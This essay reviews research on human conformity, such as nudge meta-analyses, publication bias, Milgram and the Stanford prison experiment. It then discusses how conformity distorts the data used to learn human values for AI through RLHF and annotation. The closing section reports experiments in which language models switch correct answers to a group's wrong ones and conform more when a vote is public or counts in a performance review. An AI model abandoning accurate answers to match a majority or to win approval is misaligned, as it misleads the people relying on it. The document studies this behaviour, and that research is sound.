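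Robust Bayesian meta-analysis is meant to avoid the choice by fitting many such models and giving more weight to those that predict the data best. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) applied it to 144 effects from 91 field studies of attempts to get people to live more sustainably without paying them. The correction lowered the average effect from d = 0.09 to 0.00, and the data favoured an average effect of zero over a nonzero one by more than 60 to 1. But nearly all the weight went to PET. When they left out PET and PEESE, the average was 0.06 and the data favoured neither conclusion.

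The two versions of the correction agree more closely on social comparisons, where the average of the 32 effects fell from 0.08 to 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the version. The average of the 18 effects on towel reuse fell from 0.17 to 0.02 or 0.05. In both cases the data are still compatible with an effect of about 0.2, so the corrections lower the best estimate a lot but leave the size of the effect uncertain.

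*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies, in which two correction methods disagreed even more sharply. Averaging over publication-bias models gave an estimate of 0.29, while correcting for small-study effects gave 0.004. A corrected average is better than an uncorrected one, but it depends heavily on why the analyst thinks small studies give different results.

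### The argument over nudges

Norm messages are a type of nudge. Nudges steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43. They reported moderate publication bias but kept the uncorrected average as their main result.

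Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and got an average effect of 0.04. For nudges that work by giving information, which include messages about what others do, the average fell from 0.25 to 0.00, and the data favoured no average effect by 34 to 1. It is easy to read too much into the title, though. Across all nudges, the data fitted a zero and a nonzero average effect about equally well, so they don't show that the average is zero. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11, with weak evidence that it was real.

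Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Several methods therefore indicate that 0.43 is far too high. They also stressed how much the effects vary. If publication bias was severe, 95% of the effects would lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08, although uneven publication bias could have created part of that spread.

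Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero averages come partly from the assumption, in both reanalyses' models, that true effects follow a bell curve. Only 9% of the published effects are negative, so a bell curve centred near zero fits only if many negative results went unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired.

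This is a good objection, but the post's own estimate, an average of 0.37 for the positive results, is less useful than it looks. Leaving out negative results raises almost any average, and a town council choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance whether it will get a positive result.

The psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn think the average is meaningless, with or without a correction. *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), on their blog Data Colada, traces the largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, to a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. The researcher who ran that study told them that it had nothing to do with nudging. The largest effect of a reminder came from a study of bedtime texts sent to 46 teenagers. The original researchers reported that the texts made no significant difference overall, but the meta-analysis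 selected only the 20 white students, among whom the difference was significant.

Averages over norm messages alone combine more similar studies, and the corrected average in Papakonstantinou and colleagues' review of health messages was also close to zero. The studies with the lowest risk of bias had a higher uncorrected average than the full set (0.19 against 0.14), which doesn't fit the usual explanation that weak studies inflate the result. However, even a well-run study can be published because of a lucky result. The fairest reading is that a single norm message usually has little effect, and that nobody can yet say reliably which ones have more.

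### Every trial, published or not

A better way to deal with missing studies is to find them. Two American government teams, the Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American branch of the Behavioural Insights Team, recorded every trial they ran. *RCTs to Scale*, a working paper by DellaVigna and Linos (2020), compares 126 of the teams' randomised trials, which covered 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing, such as getting a vaccination, by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 percentage points in the government trials.

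The journal trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge against about 10,000. They also showed signs of selection. The strongest result fell just above the significance threshold in nine papers, but in an equally wide band below it in only two. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being written up and published. Correcting for this lowered the journals' average to 3.2 points, with a margin of error that included 1.4.

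The working paper concluded that selection, made worse by small samples, could explain the whole gap. In the version published in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to this selection and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

Some of the journal studies were also bad. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) points out that the three largest effects came from one Swedish supermarket, where a researcher dressed as an employee spoke to shoppers about organic bananas. The effects were measured against the previous week's sales, not against a randomly chosen group of shoppers. DellaVigna and Linos replied that removing the faulty studies lowers the journals' average to 6.4 points, still more than four times the government figure.

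People asked to predict the government result before publication gave a median guess of 4 points, nearly three times the actual 1.4, although people who ran nudges for a living guessed about 2. Readers who know norm research mainly from famous papers should probably lower their expectations by a similar amount. Most of these nudges combined several techniques, such as simpler wording, reminders and comparisons with other people, so the 1.4 points are not an estimate of the effect of norm messages alone.

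### Milgram and Stanford

Textbooks often present conformity research alongside two studies of a different kind. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told 40 men to give another man an electric shock for each mistake he made in a memory test, raising the voltage every time. The other man was an actor who received no shocks. Twenty-six of the 40 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

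For *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), Gina Perry studied the recordings and papers in Milgram's archive and found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people to continue, and that many participants had doubted the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Perry and colleagues examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, in which participants who fully believed in the shocks tended to stop earlier. That would mean Milgram's famous obedience rate overstates how many people will hurt someone when told to. But Milgram asked about belief after the experiment, when participants who had gone to the end had good reason to say they had never believed the shocks were real.

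The 65% obedience rate also comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined data from 21 versions in *Meta-Milgram* and found that about 44% of participants continued to the maximum shock.

Researchers in several other countries ran the full procedure in the 1970s, but more recent replications have mostly stopped partway, for ethical reasons. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger stopped at 150 volts, when the actor first demands to be let out. Seventy per cent of his participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's version. In Poland, Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 90% of 80 people pressed all ten switches they were asked to press. So willingness to obey up to that point replicates well, but neither study shows how many people today would go on to the last switch.

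The part of Milgram's work closest to conformity is less secure. When two other supposed participants refused to continue, only 4 of his 40 subjects went to the end. When Burger had only one person refuse, 63% were still ready to go on, hardly fewer than without a refusal. One early refusal is weaker than two, but Burger's result doesn't confirm that seeing someone refuse frees people to follow their conscience.

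The Stanford prison experiment is weaker evidence. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned young men at random to play guards or prisoners in a university basement, and ended the study after six days because some guards had become abusive. He concluded that the situation had produced the cruelty. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used the archive and interviews with participants to show that the researchers had told the guards what kind of prison they wanted and suggested ways to run it. Zimbardo disputed this criticism, but guards who follow such guidance can't show what the role alone does to people.

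None of the four claims about social shaping depends on either study. Milgram's participants often protested and trembled as they went on, which suggests that they were acting against their private values rather than changing them. The popular claim that a role can remake a decent person within days does depend on the Stanford experiment, and has very little support without it.

### What repeating a study can't fix

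Repeating a flawed design reproduces the flaw. One such flaw is a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and help to produce it. In 1975 Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi described the set-up of the Stanford prison experiment to students who had not heard of it, and about four in five worked out the hypothesis.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) hinted at the answers they expected on 11 standard tasks and estimated that such hints typically shift responses by about 0.13 standard deviations. That is far smaller than the effect in the line experiments, but about as large as the uncorrected average effect of norm messages on health. Studies that ask people what they intend to do right after showing them a norm are therefore the most exposed to this bias. Studies of drivers in a car park or households that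 get a letter about electricity are less exposed, because these people mostly don't know that anyone is studying them.

The line experiments have a related weakness, since the confederates have to act. Kazuo Mori and Miho Arai (2010) avoided this by using polarising glasses that made one member of each group of four see different lines from the rest, so that everyone answered honestly. Women who saw the odd lines conformed about as often as Asch's students, but men did not. The study, of 104 Japanese students who mostly knew each other, is too small to explain the difference between men and women, but it shows that conformity on lines doesn't depend on bad acting. FORRT's chapter on conformity wrongly describes it as a computerised experiment with actors.

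Reliance on student samples is a smaller problem than critics usually suggest, at least within rich countries. Franzen and Wöhner found nearly as much conformity in Bern's general population as among students. In Papakonstantinou and colleagues' review, norm messages about health seemed to work better on students by 0.17 standard deviations, but that advantage shrank to 0.01 after correction. Geography is a bigger limitation. By FORRT's count, 116 of the 133 line experiments that Bond and Smith collected took place in the United States or Europe.

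The reliance on strangers and trivial tasks is harder to fix. Participants don't have to live with the confederates after the session, and judging a line or reusing a towel doesn't change their lives. This could bias the results either way. A spouse, a congregation or an employer can give or withhold far more than a stranger can, so laboratory experiments may understate the pressure people face. But people also have more reason to resist when an issue matters to them, as the students in Aramovich and colleagues' study did over torture. Repeating the same experiment with another thousand students would not show which effect is stronger.

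Of the 89 health studies that tested norm messages, 34 measured the outcome immediately, and few checked whether the message had changed what people believed about others. A null result could therefore mean that people learned the norm and ignored it, or that they never took it in. Only the first would count against the idea that norms guide behaviour.

### Where the findings stand

Publication bias most weakens the evidence that people change their behaviour when they learn what others do. The evidence that people change their answers when others are present holds up well. The few studies that bear on private values have mostly avoided both replication failures and publication bias, but only because hardly anyone has tried to repeat them.

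In the table, "untested" means that a finding rests on a single study or on no experiment. The last column gives the claim that loses support if the finding is wrong: that people change their answers around others (1), that they change their behaviour when they learn what others do (2), that their private values change (3), or that other people's conduct formed those values originally (4).

| Status | Finding | Claim at risk |
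|---|---|---|
| Replicated | People repeat a unanimous group's wrong answer about lines | 1 |
| Replicated | Stated political and moral opinions move towards a group's | 1 |
| Replicated | People litter more where others have littered | 2 |
| Replicated | Group estimates of the motionless light persist when people judge alone | 3, slightly, since these are not values |
| Replicated | Members of a group misjudge what most of them think or do | None directly |
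| Replicated but smaller | Comparisons with neighbours reduce electricity use | 2 |
| Contested | One-off norm messages improve health behaviour on average | 2 |
| Contested | Norm signs make hotel guests reuse towels | 2 |
| Contested | A party's position outweighs the content of a policy | 1 |
| Contested | Most people will obey an order to harm a stranger | None |
| Contested | Playing a guard makes ordinary people cruel | None |
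| Untested | Correcting Saudi men's guesses led more of their wives to apply for jobs | 2 |
| Untested | Male students at Princeton drifted towards a drinking norm they had misjudged | 3 |
| Untested | Bennington students kept their new politics for decades | 3 |
| Untested | Children take their values from the conduct of the people around them | 4 |

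## What a system learns from behaviour that is partly conformity

Engineers who want an AI system to act on human values mostly have it learn them from what people write, choose and do. Some of that behaviour is conformity, and the system learns from that too. How much this matters depends on how the system learns, and even more on whether people were right about what others thought.

### Three ways to learn values from conduct

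A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human text, and it picks up people's written opinions along with grammar and facts. This text records the values people stated, mostly when they expected others to read them. The men in Riyadh who favoured women working but avoided the subject would have added little text expressing that view.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that people explaining how things are done in their community usually mention only the preferred option. Suppose half of the groups someone belongs to rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. She will usually hear about A and C but not B, even though no group ranks B last. Text can therefore exaggerate disagreement in some places, while conformity hides it in others.

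In preference learning, people called annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The usual formula for the reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

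Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A, a lead of 1 for A means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Engineers adjust the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If many annotators judge one pair, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share choosing A to the share choosing B.

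*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's assumptions that comparisons are independent and unaffected by who the annotator is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are judgements made under instructions, time pressure and a cultural context, not ground truth. The formula has no separate term for any of these influences, so an annotator's wish to fit in would raise or lower the score just as her opinion of the answer does.

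A system can also infer people's goals from their actions without asking anyone, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning. The system assumes that people tend to choose what serves their goals, and looks for the goals that would make their observed choices likely. It therefore learns enacted values. If it observed the household in Riyadh, it would probably conclude that the husband wants his wife at home.

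Engineers could add social pressure to the list of possible motives, but then too many explanations would fit the same behaviour. In Gavrilets and colleagues' model of a tight culture, the woman who favours the new norm but thinks others strongly oppose it gets a value of 0.17 from publicly supporting the old one. A woman who completely opposes the new norm (*y* = −1) and thinks others oppose it only mildly (*ỹ* = −0.34) also gets 0.17. Both support the old norm in public, so an observer could tell them apart only by seeing what each does when alone, or after she learns what the others really think.

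### What conformity does to the numbers

The next two examples use invented numbers. In the first, 60% of people privately prefer A and 40% prefer B. Everyone knows which side is larger, and a third of the minority goes along with the majority. That moves about 13 people in every hundred, so 73% choose A in the data and 27% choose B. The true log-odds of preferring A are ln(60/40), or 0.41, but the reward model learns ln(73.3/26.7), or 1.01, which is about 2.5 times the true value.

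If the system only has to choose between A and B, it will still choose what most people prefer. The error matters when it has to weigh the preference for A against something else. Suppose B has a further advantage worth 0.7 on the same scale. The private scores would then favour B, but the learned scores would still favour A.

A third is probably too high for moral questions, since at most about a fifth gave way in the Polish video study. With a fifth, the data would show 68% for A, and the gap would be 1.9 times as large as it should be.

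Many projects also collect several labels per item and keep only the majority label. The table shows what happens if five randomly chosen people judge each item. In the last row, people wrongly believe that most others prefer B, and a third of A's supporters conform by choosing B.

| Situation | Share for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private choices | 60% | 0.41 |
| Private choices, majority of five | 68% | 0.77 |
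| A third of the minority goes along | 73% | 1.01 |
| A third of the minority goes along, majority of five | 88% | 1.97 |
| A third of the majority goes along with B by mistake | 40% | −0.41 |

Majority voting reduces the minority's share of the labels even when everyone answers honestly, and it compounds the effect of conformity when they don't. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts these "hard" labels with "soft" ones, which keep the whole distribution of answers. Soft labels would avoid the distortion from voting but not from conformity, because a person who has conformed looks like a sincere supporter of the majority answer.

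The second illustration uses a scale. Suppose each person's stated value *s* is a mixture of their private value *v* and the norm they perceive, *p*:

$$s = (1 - \lambda)v + \lambda p$$

The weight λ measures how far people conform. If everyone correctly perceives the average of the stated values, then *p* equals that average, and averaging both sides of the equation gives:

$$\bar{s} = (1 - \lambda)\bar{v} + \lambda\bar{s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar{s} = \bar{v}$$

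The average stays the same, but the spread shrinks to (1 − λ) times its true size. If private values on a scale from 0 to 10 have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and λ is 0.4, then stated values also average 6, but their standard deviation is 1.2. Someone whose private value is 10 says 8.4.

Now suppose everyone misjudges the stated average by an amount *b*. Then *p* is the stated average plus *b*, and the same steps give:

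$$\bar{s} = \bar{v} + \frac{\lambda b}{1 - \lambda}$$

If people think the average is 2 points lower than it is, the stated average falls by 0.4 × 2/0.6, or 1.33 points, to 4.67. This is more than λ times the error, which is 0.8, because each person's concession lowers the average that everyone else then underestimates. Collecting more answers would not correct the stated average, since they would all be shifted in the same direction.

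In these illustrations, conformity hides minority views but shifts the average only when people misjudge what others think. On a yes-or-no question, conformity alone only enlarges an existing lead, and the less popular side can appear ahead only if people are mistaken about what others think. The second illustration assumes that everyone conforms to the same degree. If people on one side of an issue have more to fear from speaking up, the average will shift even when everyone judges it correctly.

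### Are annotators' labels socially influenced?

Annotators mostly work alone and don't hear anyone else's answer, which should protect their labels from the kind of pressure Asch studied. I know of no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that showed annotators their peers' labels and measured how much their own changed. The closest older evidence is the news site experiment in which one fake up-vote raised a comment's final score by 25%.

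There is good evidence that annotators follow a machine's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 people to mark which themes came up in excerpts from community conversations, such as what had led New Yorkers to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if three chose it. Unaided annotators chose 40% of the themes that the language model GPT-4 had suggested for the same excerpts. Annotators who could see its suggestions chose between 81% and 87%. The number of excerpts marked with one theme, "basing decisions on data", rose from 4 to 19.

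With the suggestions already highlighted on the screen, all five annotators agreed on 38% of the suggested themes, up from 8%. Someone who didn't know about the suggestions would think five people had independently reached the same view. The annotators may have trusted the model, wanted to save effort or noticed themes they would otherwise have missed. They were identifying themes, not judging what is good, so the effect may not be the same size for value judgements.

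Pay may also influence labels. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on how researchers collect labels, reports that workers who fear not being paid suppress their own view and guess "what the requester wants". This would be normative influence without a group, and the label would record what the worker thought the requester's norm was. But the review cites only three papers for the claim and does not estimate how many labels this behaviour affects.

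Quality control can produce conforming data even if no annotator conforms. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, eight workers labelled each post. The researchers threw out the work of anyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than a quarter of the time. Later they admitted only workers who had matched it at least half the time. This is a sensible way to catch people who click without reading, and it is often clear which side a post takes. On a question of value, the same rule would remove sincere people with unusual views. Workers who knew of the rule would also have a reason to guess the majority's answer.

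Some projects try to prevent outside influence. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes preferences collected from 3,603 annotators in five countries, who were instructed to give their individual opinion and not be swayed by social media or the news. The instruction may discourage people from looking up what others think, but it can't undo influence from before they began.

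Annotators also disagree too often for conformity alone to explain their labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a data set in which two experts judged each item and found that they disagreed 50.1% of the time. Two people repeating the same well-known norm should agree more often than that. The study's overall ranking of AI models was the same with expert labels as with crowd labels, so individual labels can be unreliable even when the overall results seem stable.

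Some of this disagreement exists within a single person. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In a data set about harmful requests, another gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. The inconsistent annotators tended to see less harm. Part of that pattern may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

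Ghafouri and colleagues did not test social influence, but their findings suggest it could do the most damage when annotators have no settled view of a reply. People in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment conformed less when they had first written down their own answer. An annotator without a settled view has no answer to stick to, so a hint about what others chose could decide her label.

### Do language models share people's mistakes about each other?

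People who misjudge their neighbours also write about them, so a language model might learn the mistake from their text. It might equally learn the correct figure from a published survey.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested four models, all now old, on how well they could predict people's estimates, in 125 countries, of the share of their compatriots who would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. They compared the predictions with the large survey in which people had underestimated their compatriots' willingness to give. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicted an average underestimate of 27.3 percentage points, close to the survey's cross-country average of 28.7. Its predictions for individual countries correlated with the real gaps at 0.77, compared with only 0.15 for Gemini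 2.5 Flash.

This shows that some models can describe the human error, but it doesn't show that they make it themselves. For the main results, the researchers told each model how many people in the country were actually willing to pay, then asked what the public would guess. A person can know that most people overestimate immigration without overestimating it themselves. The task also doesn't seem to need much insight, since an ordinary regression on the same national statistics did about as well as Claude.

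A direct test would ask a model how many people in a country would pay, without giving it the survey result, and see whether its answer was closer to the truth or to the public's guess. No such test from 2025 or 2026 has been found. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) uses Prentice and Miller's drinking study as a benchmark for simulated people. It tests whether simulated students rate their own comfort with drinking differently from other students', and whether they overestimate how alike the others are. Even a perfect match with the original results would be hard to interpret, because the models' training text very likely includes descriptions of such a well-known study.

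Whether models give way to a group themselves is a separate question, which researchers have tested much more.

### Should conformity be subtracted?

Even if engineers could tell exactly which part of people's behaviour was conformity, they would still have to decide what to do with it, and at least three answers are defensible.

Designers could treat conformity as noise and try to recover people's private values. This makes most sense when people misjudge what others think. If a husband keeps quiet because he wrongly expects disapproval, a system that treats his silence as his opinion helps neither him nor his wife.

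The correction, however, depends heavily on the assumed rate of conformity. In the first illustration, an analyst who knows that a third of the minority gave way can divide the observed 27% by two-thirds and recover the true 40%. If she assumes that half gave way, she gets 53% and concludes that most people privately prefer B. If she assumes a fifth, she gets 33%. A wrong guess about conformity can mislead her more than ignoring it would. She can't determine the rate from the comparisons alone, since 73% for A could also mean that 73% sincerely prefer it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related result, that choices between two answers aren't enough to identify the mix of annotator types behind them. That requires rankings of three or more answers, but people can conform in a ranking too. Asking the same people in public and in private would be more useful.

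Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a more ambitious way to go beyond what people say they want. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as having a very advanced AI do what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control.

Extrapolated volition doesn't remove all social influence, however. The definition in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also includes what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". People who grow up together learn from each other, but they also wear down each other's objections, and the phrase leaves open which of these should count.

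Leibo and colleagues object that the proposal treats moral disagreement as a product of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. This is only partly fair, because on Arbital's account the AI acts only to the extent that most people, once idealised, would want the same things. The proposal therefore allows for disagreements that survive idealisation, but if there are many, it gives the AI little guidance.

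A value's social origin doesn't show that it is mistaken, which is a deeper problem for anyone who wants to subtract social influence. Most people who think cruelty is wrong were taught so as children. They might think otherwise if they had grown up among people who enjoyed public executions, but this is no reason to doubt that cruelty is wrong. The students in Asch's experiment who said that independence was better than conformity had presumably learned that from someone too. If social origin discredited a value, it would discredit theirs, along with the wish to subtract conformity.

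How people came to hold a view can still matter. If they would have come to hold it whether or not there were good reasons for it, the fact that they hold it is poor evidence in its favour, so we should look for other evidence, which may exist. We can also ask what keeps a value in place now. The husband's silence depends on a false belief about his neighbours and should weaken when he learns the truth. His view that women should be free to work may be just as social in origin, but it doesn't depend on that mistake. A system can safely subtract only the effect of the mistake.

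### Or kept as information?

Another approach is to keep conforming behaviour in the data and record its circumstances. Someone who follows others may be using what they know. She may also be showing that she cares about getting on with them, as Hodges and Geyer suggested of Asch's students. An assistant with a record of her being blunt with her sister and tactful with her employer can serve her better than one that averages the two or discards the tact as noise.

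Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They distinguish this from cases where the person has no preference, or where the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers. Conformity could belong in either category. A model should learn from a choice made by deferring to a friend who knows the subject, but not from one made by copying whichever answer is highlighted.

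The main objection to keeping conforming choices is that a system may count the same evidence many times. In an information cascade, a thousand people can make the same choice based on one or two private signals. To avoid this, the system would need to know what each person had seen before choosing and what she believed others thought. A standard preference data set contains only a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Until annotators also report what they expect others to choose, conforming choices will mostly stay in the data without being marked as conforming.

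### Or is there nothing else to learn?

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, go further and argue that people mostly don't consult a stock of private values to decide how to act. Instead, people work out what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does there. They do this by completing a pattern built up from memory, much as a language model completes a text. On this account, preferences are mostly a product of the same process. Someone who remembers many happy evenings of folk music concludes that she is the sort of person who likes it, and chooses it again. Leibo and colleagues quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie's view that "people approve of monogamy because they participate in a monogamous way of life", and not the other way round.

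If this is right, subtracting conformity would leave very little, and a system should learn appropriateness, meaning what a given community accepts in a given setting. Leibo and colleagues define norms by their enforcement, so behaviour is normative when people widely and conventionally approve of it or disapprove of its absence. Some norms are explicit rules. People follow and enforce other norms, such as how close to stand to someone, without being able to state them precisely.

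The best argument for the theory is practical. A comedy-writing assistant and a kindergarten teacher's assistant should behave differently, and no single list of human values explains how they should differ. Societies also function even though their members disagree about fundamental things. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), a later statement of the same outlook, argues that a society can be stable without shared values, because courts, customs and a sense of what is appropriate can keep the peace. An AI that learned these would not have to discover what everyone ultimately wants.

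The theory is harder to assess as an account of where preferences come from. Leibo and colleagues argue for it mainly on grounds of simplicity. They show that a sufficiently powerful pattern-completer could imitate someone who maximises any goal, and conclude that their theory explains at least as much as theories based on goals. But a theory that can accommodate any behaviour is difficult to test. For example, 29 of Asch's students held out against the group on every trial. Leibo and colleagues could explain this by another norm, perhaps one about honesty, but they could have offered a similar explanation if those students had all given way. They also allow for non-social influences, such as the pain of touching a fire, so their claim is weaker than "nothing but norms".

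The main objection is moral. Leibo and colleagues imagine that all of someone's memories of people saying "hello" change to memories of them saying "duck duck duck". She would start greeting people that way, and she would be right to, because a greeting only has to be one that others recognise. If her memories changed so that everyone she had known approved of slavery, she might come to approve of it too, but she would be wrong. Leibo and colleagues accept that past societies considered slavery appropriate and that "appropriate" does not mean "morally good". They also cite the Princeton drinking study as a case in which appropriateness may lead people to harm themselves. They propose keeping the means of settling conflicts healthy so that bad norms can change, but they need some standard besides a norm's acceptance to call it bad.

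Their definition also makes pluralistic ignorance hard to detect. Suppose the men in Riyadh do frown on working wives when they are together, because each thinks the others expect it. Their disapproval is then widespread and conventional, so the norm is real, even though most of the men who enforce it privately disagree. A system that learned appropriateness perfectly would learn this norm, correctly predict how the husband's friends would react, and advise him to keep quiet.

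## Conformity experiments on language models

Researchers have given language models many versions of Asch's experiment, and most report that the models move towards a group's answer. The models might have learned to conform from human text, but a model can also change its answer for reasons that have little to do with human conformity. Most of these experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

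### Asch's design in a prompt

In these experiments, the confederates are answers written into the model's prompt. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first asked a model each question alone and, for factual questions, kept only those it answered correctly. They then asked again in a prompt that listed up to nine earlier participants, who all gave the same answer, different from the model's. Models conformed more as the list grew, on both factual questions and political opinions. When the listed participants gave random wrong answers instead, a longer list made little difference, so unanimity mattered more than the dialogue format. Models also conformed more when they had been less sure of their first answer. Conformity fell when one participant gave a different wrong answer, as it had in Asch's experiments when the dissenter was wildly wrong.

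Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six frontier models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on ten sentences with a missing word. They asked each question 100 times because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Each model first filled in the blanks, and any word that made up at least 5% of its replies counted as one of its preferred words. A separate model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, at a near, medium or far distance in meaning from its favourite.

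The test was multiple choice. The model chose among two of these words and two fillers, first alone and then after a list of answers from one, two, five or ten participants. The participants all picked whichever of the two main words the model had chosen less often alone.

In one sentence, a student named Anna has revised for weeks but still has a feeling of ____ when she sees trigonometry in her exam. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol favoured "dread". The table shows the percentage of times it chose another word after the participants had done so.

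| Participants' word | Alone | 1 other | 2 others | 5 others | 10 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anxiety (near) | 0 | 22 | 66 | 96 | 68 |
| unease (medium) | 0 | 2 | 28 | 36 | 43 |
| excitement (far) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all the models and sentences, the largest shifts were towards words the model already used. Their share rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. With ten participants, the share rose by 30 points for near words and 24 for medium words, but did not rise for far words. The average shifts hardly changed between five and ten participants. All six models conformed, and with ten participants their shifts towards words they already used ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

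Asch's students often gave answers that were plainly wrong. The closest match here to a plainly wrong answer is "excitement", and no model moved more than two points towards words that far from its own. A model that switches from "dread" to "anxiety" has changed its answer very little. The 49 points therefore look more like Sherif's result, where people who had no firm answer settled on a shared one, than like Asch's.

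Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that shifts towards a model's own words resemble informational influence, and that shifts towards words it never wrote are closer to normative influence. I don't think "normative" fits the second kind of shift. "Anxiety" is a good answer to the question even if the model had never written it, and ten people choosing it is some evidence in its favour.

Models sometimes give up correct answers for wrong ones. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on nine tasks with a single right answer, including a text version of Asch's lines. After seven participants all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to it 13.3% of the time. One small model switched in 40.8% of cases and no other model did so in more than 16.9%, so the average is higher than the typical model's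 rate.

### Who is watching and who is speaking

A model that treats other people's answers only as evidence should answer the same way whether or not they will see its answer. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) by having models vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana in a room. In the prompt, they gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that a few others preferred the alternative. They then added one sentence saying either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see the model's name and vote.

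Four of the six models conformed more when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to public voting, but conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Five models also showed informational influence, conforming more when the others had supposedly seen the room's wall colour and lighting.

The effect of the public ballot is hard to explain as use of evidence, because the others' opinions are just as informative when the ballot is secret. But the effect doesn't show that the models wanted approval. They had no stake in the fruit, and even their preference came from the prompt. A model that was only predicting what a person in that meeting would do might vote the same way. It might also treat a sentence about performance reviews as a hint about the answer the researcher expected, as human participants sometimes do.

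The same doubt applies to *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), an attempt to produce pluralistic ignorance among models. In each of 100 scenarios, on subjects such as overwork, paternity leave and drinking, YS gave 16 of 20 agents a private belief opposing a norm. These agents stated the belief when asked in private, but in group discussion 64% to 94% of them, depending on the model, made statements that were neutral or supported the norm. They had been told to fit in and not be difficult, and that most others supported the norm. When YS removed both the goal and the claim about others, the range was still 52% to 92%, so the instructions don't fully explain the gap between private and public statements. But since YS assigned the private beliefs, the experiment shows how models play people who hide their views, and it can't show that models hide views of their own.

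Soffer and colleagues told models that the majority belonged either to their own group or to another one. The groups were AI and human, two different model families, or the arbitrary labels Blue and Green. On average, models followed the majority's wrong answer 16.7% of the time when it came from their own group and 7.6% when it came from another. Conformity to another group was lowest, at 4.2%, with the colour labels. A human majority had about as much influence as one with no label.

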